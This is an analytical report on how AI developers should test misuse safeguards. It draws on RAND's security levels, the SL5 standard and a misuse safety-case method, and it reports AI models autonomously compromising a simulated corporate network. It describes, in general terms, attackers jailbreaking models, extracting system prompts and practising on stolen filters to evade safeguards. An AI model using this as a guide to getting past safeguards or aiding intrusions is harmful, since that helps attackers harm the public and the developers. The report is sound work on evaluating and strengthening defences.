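Any claim about security implies something about what attackers know. If a developer protects its filter against criminals but not against foreign intelligence agencies, testers checking whether it would stop such an agency should be given the filter at the start. The best-known vocabulary for these claims is a set of security levels from RAND, a US research institute, which is precise enough to turn this idea into a rule. However, the levels concern theft, and attackers learn much of what they know about a deployed system by using it.

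### RAND's levels for model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) examines what it would take to prevent the theft of a frontier model's weights. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. It sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC) by what an attacker can put into a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
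|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Crime syndicates, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups |
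| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

RAND put insiders and crime syndicates in the same class because defending against either takes a similar investment. An insider has far less money than a syndicate but already has access.

The researchers listed 38 ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories that range from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and military takeover. Experts rated, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), how likely one operation of each class was to succeed with each method against an average technology company. As a starting point, RAND put the defence against a method at the lowest security level whose matching attacker class scored above 1. If a method scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and 3 for OC4, its defence would first appear at SL4. Eight of the 38 methods were probably infeasible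 for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the stronger two, so a company that prepares only for criminals could overlook all eight.

Each security level matches one class of attacker. An SL1 system can "likely" stop OC1 operations, and SL2 through SL4 are defined similarly, for most operations of the matching class. RAND defines SL5 more cautiously, as a system that could plausibly be claimed to stop most OC5 operations, and in 2024 it considered this level out of reach.

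The requirements become much stricter at higher levels. At SL2, the weights stay on servers, not laptops. At SL3, authorised staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and SL5 keeps the weights on a completely isolated network except when customers are using the model.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A claim to have reached SL4 is therefore much weaker evidence about what attackers lack than a claim to have reached SL2.

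### The 2026 extension to know-how

In July 2026, RAND extended the scheme to algorithmic insights, its term for the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) points out that an insight can be as small as a new prompt format. An employee might give that away in a short conversation, but couldn't leak a terabyte of weights that way.

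The extension keeps the five classes of attacker and adds five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. It lists 44 methods of attack in the same nine categories, of which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 38 as inherited and six as new:

- watching or listening to a building from outside
- planting cameras or microphones inside it
- looking over someone's shoulder
- drawing secrets out of people in conversation
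- getting information from former employees
- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets.

These numbers make the two lists look more closely matched than they are. For example, distillation had its own entry in 2024 but not in 2026, although the entry on model extraction covers copying a model's behaviour through queries.

Experts thought even OC1 attackers could feasibly use several of the methods, including exploiting exposed passwords and badly configured systems. These methods depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. Anthropic made this kind of mistake when it accidentally released Claude Code's source code.

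The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means limiting each secret to the people who need it. At ISL2 this is an informal habit. ISL3 adds sensitivity labels and lists of authorised people, ISL4 adds cryptographic barriers, and at ISL5 nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

A developer can choose different security levels for its weights and its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. This is a reasonable way to spend a security budget, but some attackers could then get the developer's documents but not its model.

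### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in 2025, is writing detailed requirements for the top level, SL5. The first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. The acknowledgements list security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI as contributors, but this doesn't commit either company to the standard.

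The draft's protections cover the models that a developer designates as needing SL5, along with research and software that would help a rival build comparable models. They also cover inputs that someone could use to poison a model and outputs that someone could use to distil it.

An SL5 network has no connection to the outside world, so the public can't chat with a model on it. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company that uses its own models to automate AI research, so the draft's network is for training, research and internal use. If the developer also served the same weights to customers from ordinary servers, a thief would go after those servers, and the SL5 network wouldn't protect that copy.

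### Which parts of a deployment do the levels cover?

All three documents are mainly about protecting a model's abilities, so they don't apply well to safeguards. The entries below are based on each document's stated scope, and some are judgement calls.

| Part | Weights report, 2024 | Insights report, 2026 | SL5 Standard, first draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's weights | Yes | No | Yes, if designated |
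| Fine-tune | Yes, if its owner considers it critical | The method only | Yes, if designated |
| Filter weights | Yes, if their owner considers them critical | The method only | Unclear |
| Filter training data | No | The method only | Unclear |
| System prompt | No | Any valuable technique in it | Unclear |
| Safeguard documents | No | Any valuable technique in them | Unclear |

RAND's 2024 report explicitly excludes source code, training data and the misuse of legitimate interfaces. Some of the measures it recommends protect a company's whole network, so they would also make a policy document harder to steal, but only as a side effect. A developer could reach SL3 for its weights and still keep the rules for its filters in a folder that every employee can open.

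The 2026 report comes closer to covering safeguards. It gives training on human preferences, which makes models more usable and better aligned, as an example of an insight, so a new method of training filters would probably count too. A list of blocked wordings probably wouldn't, because it is a set of decisions rather than a technique. The chemistry tutor's system prompt, which contains ordinary instructions, would fall outside the definition for the same reason.

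Filters and fine-tunes also lack the property that makes weights comparatively easy to guard, which is their size. RAND assumes that a frontier model takes up terabytes, so that a limit on outgoing data can make copying it very slow. Suppose a developer sets the limit so that a one-terabyte model would take a year to leave, which works out at about 32 kilobytes per second. At the same rate:

- a LoRA add-on for that model, at 0.8% of its size, would take about three days
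- a 16-gigabyte filter would take about six days
- the leaked text of Fable 5.2's system prompt would take about 30 seconds.

A measure that is excellent for the weights may therefore do nothing for a document.

### What the live service reveals

Security levels limit what attackers can steal, but do little to limit what they can learn as customers. Even perfect protection against theft wouldn't hide a system prompt, the identity of the base model, or what the filters block. Fable 5.2's prompt, for example, came out of the running product, and would have come out even if Anthropic's servers had met every SL5 requirement.

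An attacker can copy a model through its answers, so RAND treats model extraction and distillation as attacks on the weights and includes measures against them. SL3 limits the number of queries from one set of credentials. SL4 has the system rework its outputs before sending them, and SL5 makes every answer take the same time, so that timing reveals nothing. Uniform timing might also stop outsiders from recognising an input filter by how quickly it refuses. At ISL2, developers should keep details of sensitive techniques out of a public model's answers, metadata and error messages.

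As one of its SL2 measures, RAND suggests putting a "privately known prefix" ahead of the user's prompt to make a model more robust. This prefix works much like a system prompt, so the measure looks doubtful given the evidence on prompt leaks. The prefix may still help, but testers should have it from the start.

RAND's advice on testing supports giving testers more access. For SL3, it recommends an elite outside red team with access to the system's design and code. It explains that at that level "one must assume that attackers have unexpected access or capabilities," perhaps because they are insiders or have studied the system for longer than its developers. RAND was writing about weight theft, but an attacker could just as plausibly have studied a filter for longer than its developers.

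### A consistency rule

The levels suggest a rule for safeguard tests, though none of the three documents contains it. If a developer protects a part of its system only against attackers up to a given class, a test that concerns stronger attackers should assume that those attackers have that part.

Let *a* be the attacker's class, from 1 to 5, and let *s(p)* be the highest class against which the developer protects part *p*. The attacker's assumed knowledge is then

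known(a) = what is public or the service reveals + every part p with s(p) < a

The first term applies to everyone, whatever the developer's security level. The second grows with the attacker's strength.

The table below applies the rule to a hypothetical developer that protects its weights at level 4 and its internal documents at level 2, as in the example from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. The other levels are invented, and the whole table is this report's inference. "Yes" means testers playing that attacker should have that part.

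| Part | Protected up to | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Not protected | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Name of the base model | Not protected | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What the filters block | Not protected | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguard documents | OC2 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Filter training data | OC2 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
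| Filter weights | OC3 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tune add-on | OC3 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Base model's weights | OC4 | No | No | No | No | Yes |

To learn whether its filters would stop a crime syndicate (OC3), this developer should give its red team the safeguard documents and the filter training data. For most state-sponsored groups (OC4), it should also provide the filters' weights and the fine-tune. Testing the live filters against an OC5 attacker makes little sense, because that attacker can run a stolen copy of the model without them.

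Testing with a stolen part therefore matters only for attackers who can steal the part but not the model:

s(part) < a ≤ s(weights)

Only OC4 meets this condition for the filter weights in the table. If the developer protected the filter as well as it protects the model, no class would meet it, because anyone who could steal the filter could also steal the model.

Better security for a model's weights can call for harder safeguard tests. Suppose a developer protects both its filters and its model weights at level 2. An OC3 attacker can steal the model. If the developer then raises protection to level 4 for the model weights only, OC3 and OC4 attackers have to use the live service, and they can use a stolen copy of the filter to plan their attacks. The developer is much safer, but its old test results don't apply to these attackers because the red team didn't have the filter's weights.

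The chemistry tutor is a more extreme case because its parts belong to different companies. The base model's developer might protect the weights at level 3. The tutor's makers, a small company, might manage level 1 for their monitoring rules, filter settings and training conversations. By the rule, red teams should assume that a single professional hacker with a few weeks and $10,000 has all three but still needs the live service to get an answer from the model.

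Testers should be given the tutor's monitoring rules if an attacker could steal them, even if no attacker is likely to have done so. A crime syndicate, for example, could probably get the rules but has no reason to want them. That lack of motive affects how likely an attack is, which the operators can judge separately. The test should establish what would happen if the syndicate did steal and use them.

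The rule can also understate what weak attackers know. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a thief who can't use a stolen insight might sell it or pass it on, and the same could happen to a filter. If a state-sponsored group stole the filter and someone posted it online, every "No" in that row would become a "Yes". Meeting a security level also means only that a system will "likely" stop an attack. If it stops each attempt with 95% probability and five groups each try once, independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 23% (1 − 0.95⁵).

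### The attackers that companies name

To apply the rule to a real developer, a red team needs two lists from the developer's safety framework, one of the attackers its security should stop and one of the people its misuse safeguards should stop. In 2024, RAND observed that companies' voluntary policies often defined their levels by the attackers a model should be secure against, but did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures.

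A framework's definitions of dangerous abilities can't replace these lists. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model's cyber abilities as Critical if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out this rating. The definition describes what the model could do to other people's systems, so a tester still needs to know who is likely to attack OpenAI's own.

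Anthropic's 2025 misuse standard mentioned attackers with "realistic access levels and resources", but didn't specify whether these include a terrorist group that has bribed an employee. RAND's classes are more useful here because they put insiders and well-resourced terrorist groups together in OC3. A developer that also used RAND's classes for misuse would have to decide whether its filters should withstand attacks by someone who has read its internal documents.

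The two lists would still differ, because skill at breaking in is different from skill at causing harm. A chemist working alone, with little hacking skill, might be an OC1 attacker but could do more with an answer about nerve agents than a professional hacker could. A state's intelligence service is at the top of the security list, but the state may already employ weapons experts and have little use for a jailbreak.

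The developer should therefore ask what each person the misuse safeguards are meant to stop could steal, buy or download, rather than just match the names on the two lists. The lone chemist can get the system prompt and whatever else is public. A terrorist group with an insider can also get the documents. A developer's claim that its filters would stop a state-backed group is irrelevant if its security would stop only criminals, because the group could steal the model.

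### Does AI make theft cheaper?

RAND's classes assume that more capable attacks take more people and money. AI may be weakening that link. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who was also lead author of RAND's 2024 report, expects AI models to make attackers with few resources increasingly powerful.

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that both OpenAI models had compromised Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network AISI had built, in every completed run and without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had never succeeded. AISI had reported the first success by any model only in April, for Claude Mythos Preview on a small and weakly defended network.

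Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), AISI built it with SpecterOps, a US security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The model started on a computer with access to the network but no login details. Its goal was to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research department's part of the network. AISI gave the model only this goal, and the model did its own security research and built its own tools.

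| Model | Median time per success | Median cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. If the runs were independent, a true success rate below about 78% is unlikely. The five hours in the title may refer to a faster run than the median.

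At $168 per run, an OC1 attacker's budget of $1,000 would pay for five runs, and an OC2 attacker's $10,000 would pay for 59. It would be a mistake to conclude that anyone with $168 can now break into an AI company, though. Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no people or AI systems responded to the intrusion.
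- A mistake in the router's settings let the model reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.
- One of Windows' stronger protections for login details was off, because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The network was small and had no real users or cloud services, unlike that of most companies.

A frontier developer probably has staff watching for intruders, who would have time to react to a 15-hour attack. The router mistake is less reassuring because real networks have mistakes too, and RAND's experts considered badly configured systems exploitable even by amateurs. AISI also noted that better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved the results.

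Tests on real products suggest a limit to models' ability to find unknown flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which GPT-6 Astra looked for such flaws in software and hardware. Its success rate on challenges rated Hard was 39%, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenges rated Elite, the top category. GPT-6.2 Astra may do better.

Cheap AI attacks probably threaten a system's smaller parts more than its weights. Someone who controls an administrator account might quickly find and copy a policy document or a filter's training data. To steal the weights, though, they would still have to get terabytes of data past monitoring and limits on outgoing data, which Zero Energy didn't test. In the table above, a "No" might therefore first become a "Yes" in the rows for documents and training data.

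An attacker also needs a model that will help. AISI's results don't show what GPT-6.2 Astra would do with its public safeguards on. Someone who wanted to use it this way would first have to jailbreak it, then keep the account open through hours of suspicious activity. If they managed this, they might steal information that makes the next jailbreak easier, so a developer's cyber safeguards help protect its other safeguards as well as other companies.

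Attackers could avoid the safeguards by waiting for an open-weight model of similar ability. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber abilities, and later tests found a smaller gap. If an open-weight model matched GPT-6 Astra 6 to 10 months after its system card, it would arrive between March and July 2027. But AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability, so the wait could be longer.

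RAND defines its classes by what an operation can do, and AI changes who can mount which operation. Some people who would once have been OC1 attackers may now belong one or two classes higher. RAND's experts made their ratings well before these models existed, in 2024 for weights and around a workshop in May 2025 for insights. Until someone updates the ratings, a developer can move each attacker up one class and check whether its safeguard testers still had enough information. For the hypothetical developer in the table, this would mean assuming that a lone professional hacker has the safeguard documents and the filter training data.

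## How can knowledge assumptions be turned into a risk estimate?

To turn assumptions about attackers' knowledge into a risk estimate, a developer needs to know how long attackers at each level of knowledge take to get past the safeguards, how many attackers are at that level, and how many of them would keep trying for that long. Red teams can measure the time. The other two numbers come mostly from expert judgement, and changing them can easily double the estimate.

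According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers and outside researchers have begun exploring structured ways to turn safeguard test results into estimates of the remaining risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through one method in detail for an imaginary developer, building on UK AISI's principles for safeguard evaluation.

### The misuse safety case

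Without safeguards, the imaginary developer's model could help people cause large-scale harm, so the developer has to argue that its safeguards keep the expected harm below a threshold.

Setting the threshold means putting numbers on phrases such as "high risk". Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI defines systemic risk by scenarios in which one incident could cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in property damage. That definition sets the size of the harm, but a developer also has to decide what probability of such an incident is acceptable. If each incident killed 50 people and the threshold were one expected death a year, the yearly chance of an incident could be no higher than 2%.

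The attacker in the example is a novice with little experience in the field and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. The developer then estimates the risk in five steps:

1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that covers the stages of the route to harm. They keep it from the team that builds the safeguards, who might otherwise tune the safeguards to these requests.
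2. A red team tries to get the requests answered. Each answer gets a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards).
3. The developer plots how many requests each tester has got answered against the time that tester has spent evading the safeguards. This is the evasion-cost curve. The developer combines the testers' curves and extends them beyond the length of the test.
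4. Experts estimate how much time real attackers would be willing to spend.
5. An "uplift model" combines the curve with that willingness to estimate how much risk the assistant adds.

A separate test measures how much account bans would slow an attacker. In the main test, the system tells testers each time it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A second red team works out how much time to add per ban by trying to open new accounts despite the identity checks. If a new account took six hours to get and a tester would have been banned five times, the developer would add 30 hours. OpenAI could have used a figure like this in 2025, when UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards with account bans turned off.

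Patching causes a similar problem. The imaginary developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. The novice in the example can use at most three answers a day, but a tester with a universal jailbreak could get the whole list answered in an afternoon, before the next update. During the test, the developer therefore also updates the safeguards after every three answered requests.

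### From hours to added risk

The uplift model treats safeguards as a delay. Let *p*(*t*) be an attacker's chance of causing the harm after spending time *t* on the attempt. If an attacker without safeguards to beat would make *Q* requests per day, and evading the safeguards for *r* requests takes *E*(*r*) days in total, then

p with safeguards (r/Q + E(r)) = p without safeguards (r/Q)

If an attacker makes four requests a day, 80 requests take 20 days. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes another 60 days, the attacker's chance of success on day 80 is the same as it would have been on day 20 without safeguards. An attacker who gives up before day 80 won't have completed all 80 requests.

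The yearly risk is then

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the average damage from a successful one, and *f*(*t*) describes how the time attackers invest varies between them. The added risk is *R* with the safeguarded assistant minus *R* with no assistant at all. (In the printed formula for the second term, the chance of success is the one for an assistant without safeguards, which looks like a misprint.)

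Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They say that some of its assumptions are false, but that a developer can make them all conservative. For example, the model assumes a fixed number of attempts per year. If news of a capable assistant encouraged more people to try, the model would underestimate the risk unless the developer raised *a*.

### How much the testers know

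Clymer and colleagues require testers to have at least the same means as the novices they stand in for, including information about the safeguards. If the developer plans to describe its safeguards publicly at launch, testers need that description beforehand. After launch, testers should be able to search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets, as a novice could.

This rule sets a minimum but doesn't specify how far testers should exceed it. The example also includes only one kind of attacker, so its curves don't distinguish attackers who have read the system prompt from those who haven't.

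Another part of the safety case concerns a different kind of knowledge, which is how much testers know about the answers they are trying to get. Clymer and colleagues give three options:

| Do testers know the answer in advance? | What happens after a wrong submission? | How realistic is it for a novice? |
|---|---|---|
| No | A heavy penalty | Most realistic |
| No | No penalty, but only one submission every five minutes | Less realistic |
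| Yes | No penalty | Least realistic |

The penalty represents the time a novice would lose by acting on bad advice. It works only if the testers don't know the answers, which is hard to ensure. In a long-running test, they will eventually see the same requests again. If the developer replaces dangerous questions with harmless substitutes, the answers may be online. Giving testers the answers avoids this problem, but the developer then has to stop them from pasting an answer into a prompt and asking the model to repeat it.

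Clymer and colleagues use the middle option in their main case, and note that Anthropic did the same in a bounty programme. This option seems a reasonable compromise for novices, but the third may be more realistic for a trained chemist, who can recognise and correct a wrong answer. A chemist with an ordinary account and a novice with a stolen filter both have an advantage over the basic attacker, but a red team has to simulate these advantages separately.

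### An invented example with three kinds of attacker

The safety case can account for what attackers know about the system if the developer measures separately how much effort evasion takes at each level of knowledge. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a red team measures how long it takes to get enough harmful help from the chemistry tutor for a serious attempt. A query-only attacker needs 200 hours, an informed attacker 80, and the holder of a stolen part, such as the input filter, 10. Suppose also that the share of attackers willing to spend at least *t* hours is

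exp(−t/40)

which means that attackers give up after 40 hours on average. Finally, suppose that 25% of attackers are query-only, 65% are informed and 10% hold a stolen part.

| Attacker | Hours needed | Willing to spend them | Share of all attackers | Successes, as a share of all attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-only | 200 | 0.7% | 25% | 0.2% |
| Informed | 80 | 13.5% | 65% | 8.8% |
| Holder of a stolen part | 10 | 77.9% | 10% | 7.8% |
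| Total | | | 100% | 16.8% |

Attackers who hold a stolen part are the smallest group but account for almost half of the successes. Query-only attackers are a quarter of all attackers and account for about 1%. If the tutor's makers had tested only against query-only attackers, they would have estimated a success rate of 0.7%, too low by a factor of 25.

The makers should work out the share of successes for each group and then average those shares. Averaging the hours first would give an estimate less than half the correct figure, because the weighted average is 103 hours and only 7.6% of attackers would spend that long. The 200 hours that query-only attackers need raise the average a lot, although nearly all of those attackers would have given up by 100 hours.

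The same applies to testers with the same briefing. One informed tester might need 20 hours and another 140. If 60.7% of attackers would spend at least 20 hours, 3.0% would spend at least 140, and real attackers are equally likely to resemble either tester, 31.8% succeed. Using the testers' average of 80 hours would instead give 13.5%. Clymer and colleagues avoid this error by keeping a separate curve for each tester and combining the curves into a distribution.

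Getting past the safeguards is not the same as causing harm. To get from one to the other, suppose that there are ten attempts a year and that the tutor's help raises an attacker's chance of causing a disaster by two percentage points. The expected number of extra disasters is then

10 × 0.168 × 0.02 = 0.034 per year

or about one every 30 years. The mistaken figure of 7.6% would have given one every 66 years. This is cruder than the uplift model, in which partial help also counts.

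The weakest input is probably attackers' patience, which no red team can measure. If attackers gave up after 80 hours on average, 34.8% would succeed, about twice the earlier estimate. The split between the groups is also a guess, and 10% is probably too high a share for novices with stolen parts, unless somebody is selling the parts or has posted them online.

### What a public leak would do

The split can also change overnight. Suppose that every attacker is informed, so that 13.5% succeed, and that someone then posts the weights of the tutor's input filter. All attackers now need only ten hours, and 77.9% succeed until the company replaces the filter. If attempts are spread evenly over the year, the yearly average is

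13.5% + 5.4 percentage points × months until replacement

| Time until replacement | Average success rate over the year |
|---|---|
| No leak | 13.5% |
| One week | 14.8% |
| One month | 18.9% |
| Six months | 45.7% |

The time is counted from the leak, so a company that takes three weeks to notice it has already used most of a month. The replacement filter also has to differ enough from the old one that attacks developed on the old one no longer work.

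A company can include leaks in its estimate before any have happened. If it thinks there is a 20% chance of one leak in a year, the estimate rises by about 1.1 percentage points when the filter can be replaced in a month, or 6.4 points when replacement takes six months. Even if the 20% is rough, the company can use these two numbers to judge whether keeping a spare filter ready is worth the cost.

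Clymer and colleagues simulate a similar case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. With their example parameters, the risk takes three months to exceed the threshold, because attempts take a long time and attackers have to build on their earlier progress. A developer that responds within one month therefore has time to spare. They stress that the one-month limit is arbitrary, and suggest that developers practise their response before launch.

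The tutor example has no such lag, so it probably overstates the effect of a short leak. However, the simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts, and a leak that makes the news might bring back people who had given up. An attacker might also collect all the answers in a few days and use them long after the company has replaced the filter. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month would be too slow for harms that someone could cause within days of getting a jailbreak.

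### Worst-case or realistic assumptions?

In the first example, the tutor's makers could report that 16.8% of attackers would succeed under the realistic mix, or 77.9% if every attacker had the stolen filter.

The worst case for a safeguard test is an attacker who has every part that could be stolen separately but still needs the live service.

The main argument for using the worst case is that nobody knows the real mix of attackers. Thieves rarely disclose what they have taken, and a leak can put every attacker in the best-informed group at once. Developers also have a commercial reason to underestimate what attackers know. In the example, each percentage point of attackers who move from the informed group to the group holding the stolen filter adds 0.64 points to the overall success rate. That rate would be 11.0% if 1% of attackers held the filter and 23.2% if 20% did. A developer willing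 to accept a success rate of up to 20% might easily persuade itself that only 1% of attackers hold the filter.

One argument for realistic assumptions is that worst-case estimates lead to needless restriction. Suppose the tutor's makers could accept a success rate of 20%. If they relied on the worst-case figure, they would have to withdraw the product or make the filters much stricter, and students would lose help with ordinary chemistry. Overly strict filters are a real problem, and Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter for this reason. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative tests risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

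Cautious assumptions also multiply, so a developer that doubles its estimate at each of five steps ends up with a final figure 32 times as high. The example safety case already assumes testers who are more skilled than novices, may attempt the easiest requests first and face no penalty for wrong submissions. Also assuming that every attacker has a stolen copy of the filter may produce an estimate too high to be useful for making decisions.

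Worst-case assumptions can also favour the wrong fix. Suppose the tutor's makers can afford one of three improvements, with the first example as the starting point:

| Improvement | Worst-case success rate | Realistic success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 16.8% |
| Informed attackers need 120 hours instead of 80 | 77.9% | 11.2% |
| Holders of a stolen part need 20 hours instead of 10 | 60.7% | 15.0% |
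| Half as many attackers get a stolen part, and the rest stay informed | 77.9% | 13.5% |

A company that looked only at the worst case would choose the improvement in the third row, because the other two don't change the worst-case figure. But slowing down informed attackers prevents about three times as many successful attacks as that improvement does, and better security against theft also prevents more.

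This comparison also depends on the guessed mix of attackers, but much less than the total does. If query-only attackers stay at 25%, slowing down informed attackers is better than slowing down those who hold a stolen part, until the latter make up about a quarter of all attackers. A developer can therefore be fairly unsure of the mix and still choose the right fix. This is a good reply to the objection that realistic estimates rest on guesswork.

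The worst case is still useful as a first check. If the safeguards hold up even against attackers with the stolen filter, the developer doesn't need to estimate the mix. If they fail, the developer should report both figures and the mix it assumed, so that a regulator or customer can substitute their own. The realistic figure is better for choosing fixes and weighing the downsides of restrictions. The worst-case figure shows what a leak would do, and it can also help set a deadline for replacing the leaked part. For example, if every attacker is informed and the developer can accept a yearly average of 20%, it has about five weeks to replace a leaked filter.

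*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) shows why both kinds of result matter, although its tests varied the safeguards rather than what the testers knew. SecureBio tested versions of OpenAI's model with full safeguards, with the biology classifiers switched off, and with no biological safeguards. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests from a benchmark on evading screening, while the fully safeguarded versions always refused them. Testing only the finished product would not have revealed that nearly all the refusals depended on the classifiers, and testing only without classifiers would have greatly overstated what a user could get. SecureBio reported the weakness, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request even with the classifiers off.

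### When to test again

A risk estimate becomes outdated when the tests and guesses behind it do. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* lists new jailbreaks, new routes to harm, and easier non-AI steps along existing routes as possible reasons to update a safety case. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* commits the company more generally to reassessing safeguards if new evidence emerges. A developer would do better to list in advance the events that count as new evidence, because after a leak it will be tempted to decide that nothing important has changed.

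For knowledge about the system, the list might look like this:

| Event | What it changes in the estimate | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes a new jailbreak or the current system prompt | The hours informed attackers need | Give testers the new material and test again |
| Someone steals or leaks a part | The number of attackers who hold it | Recalculate at once, then test the replacement |
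| The developer changes the model or a filter | The hours everyone needs | Repeat the whole test |
| The product gets a new tool or a new group of users | The harmful requests, and perhaps the number of attackers | Write new requests, then repeat the test |
| A new AI model makes break-ins cheaper | The number of attackers who hold a stolen part | Ask security experts to revise the mix |
| Real users get past the safeguards faster than testers did | Possibly every assumption | Find out what those users knew |

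It helps to test in advance against attackers who have stolen part of the system, because a theft needs a quick response. If the tutor's makers already know that a stolen filter cuts an attacker's work to ten hours, they can update the risk estimate on the day of the leak. Otherwise, they have to organise a red-team exercise while attackers are using the filter.

New model versions need a fresh test even if they are more capable than the old ones. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 disclosed a change to how the models refuse high-risk requests, which OpenAI made after seeing jailbreak resistance get worse. SecureBio's work suggests that retesting can be fast. It received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, reported preliminary findings four days later, and had updated versions by November 6. It sent OpenAI its final report on November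 13, four days before the public release.

Clymer and colleagues recommend testing continuously after launch, perhaps through a bounty programme, and letting some testers search for months. This could catch new, unpublished jailbreaks, but it wouldn't reveal that someone had secretly stolen a filter.

### What OpenAI's latest safety documents assume

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". Its guidelines so far deal mainly with misalignment during training, when the model itself behaves in ways its developer didn't intend. They cover technical safeguards, operations and investigations of misalignment incidents. A training run has no customers, so the guidelines have little reason to describe what an outside attacker knows.

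On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* extended the discussion to public release. The most detailed account is an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). After release, OpenAI wants to protect the model from users who try to make it cause harm. It tests the model with automated attacks, has outsiders test its most capable models, and later searches across accounts for signs of misuse. The article mentions no assumption about what these users know.

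Such test results can delay a product. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that models and their safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage, and that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. When a model is reported to have withstood an attack, reviewers should therefore also be able to see what knowledge and resources the attacker had.

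OpenAI's other descriptions of attackers concern their intentions and means. Mowshowitz quotes the GPT-6.2 system card on "malicious misuse by human actors". A year earlier, Security Boulevard's *As Capabilities Advance Quickly OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risk* (2025) quoted the company as wanting its expert red teams to work like "a determined and well-resourced adversary". In the tutor example, the number of hours an attacker will spend depends on their determination, and resources may reduce the hours needed. Neither term specifies whether the attacker has read the system prompt or practised on a stolen filter, which made the difference between 200 hours and 10. OpenAI would most naturally specify this in the threat-modelling section of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), next to the test results that depend on it.
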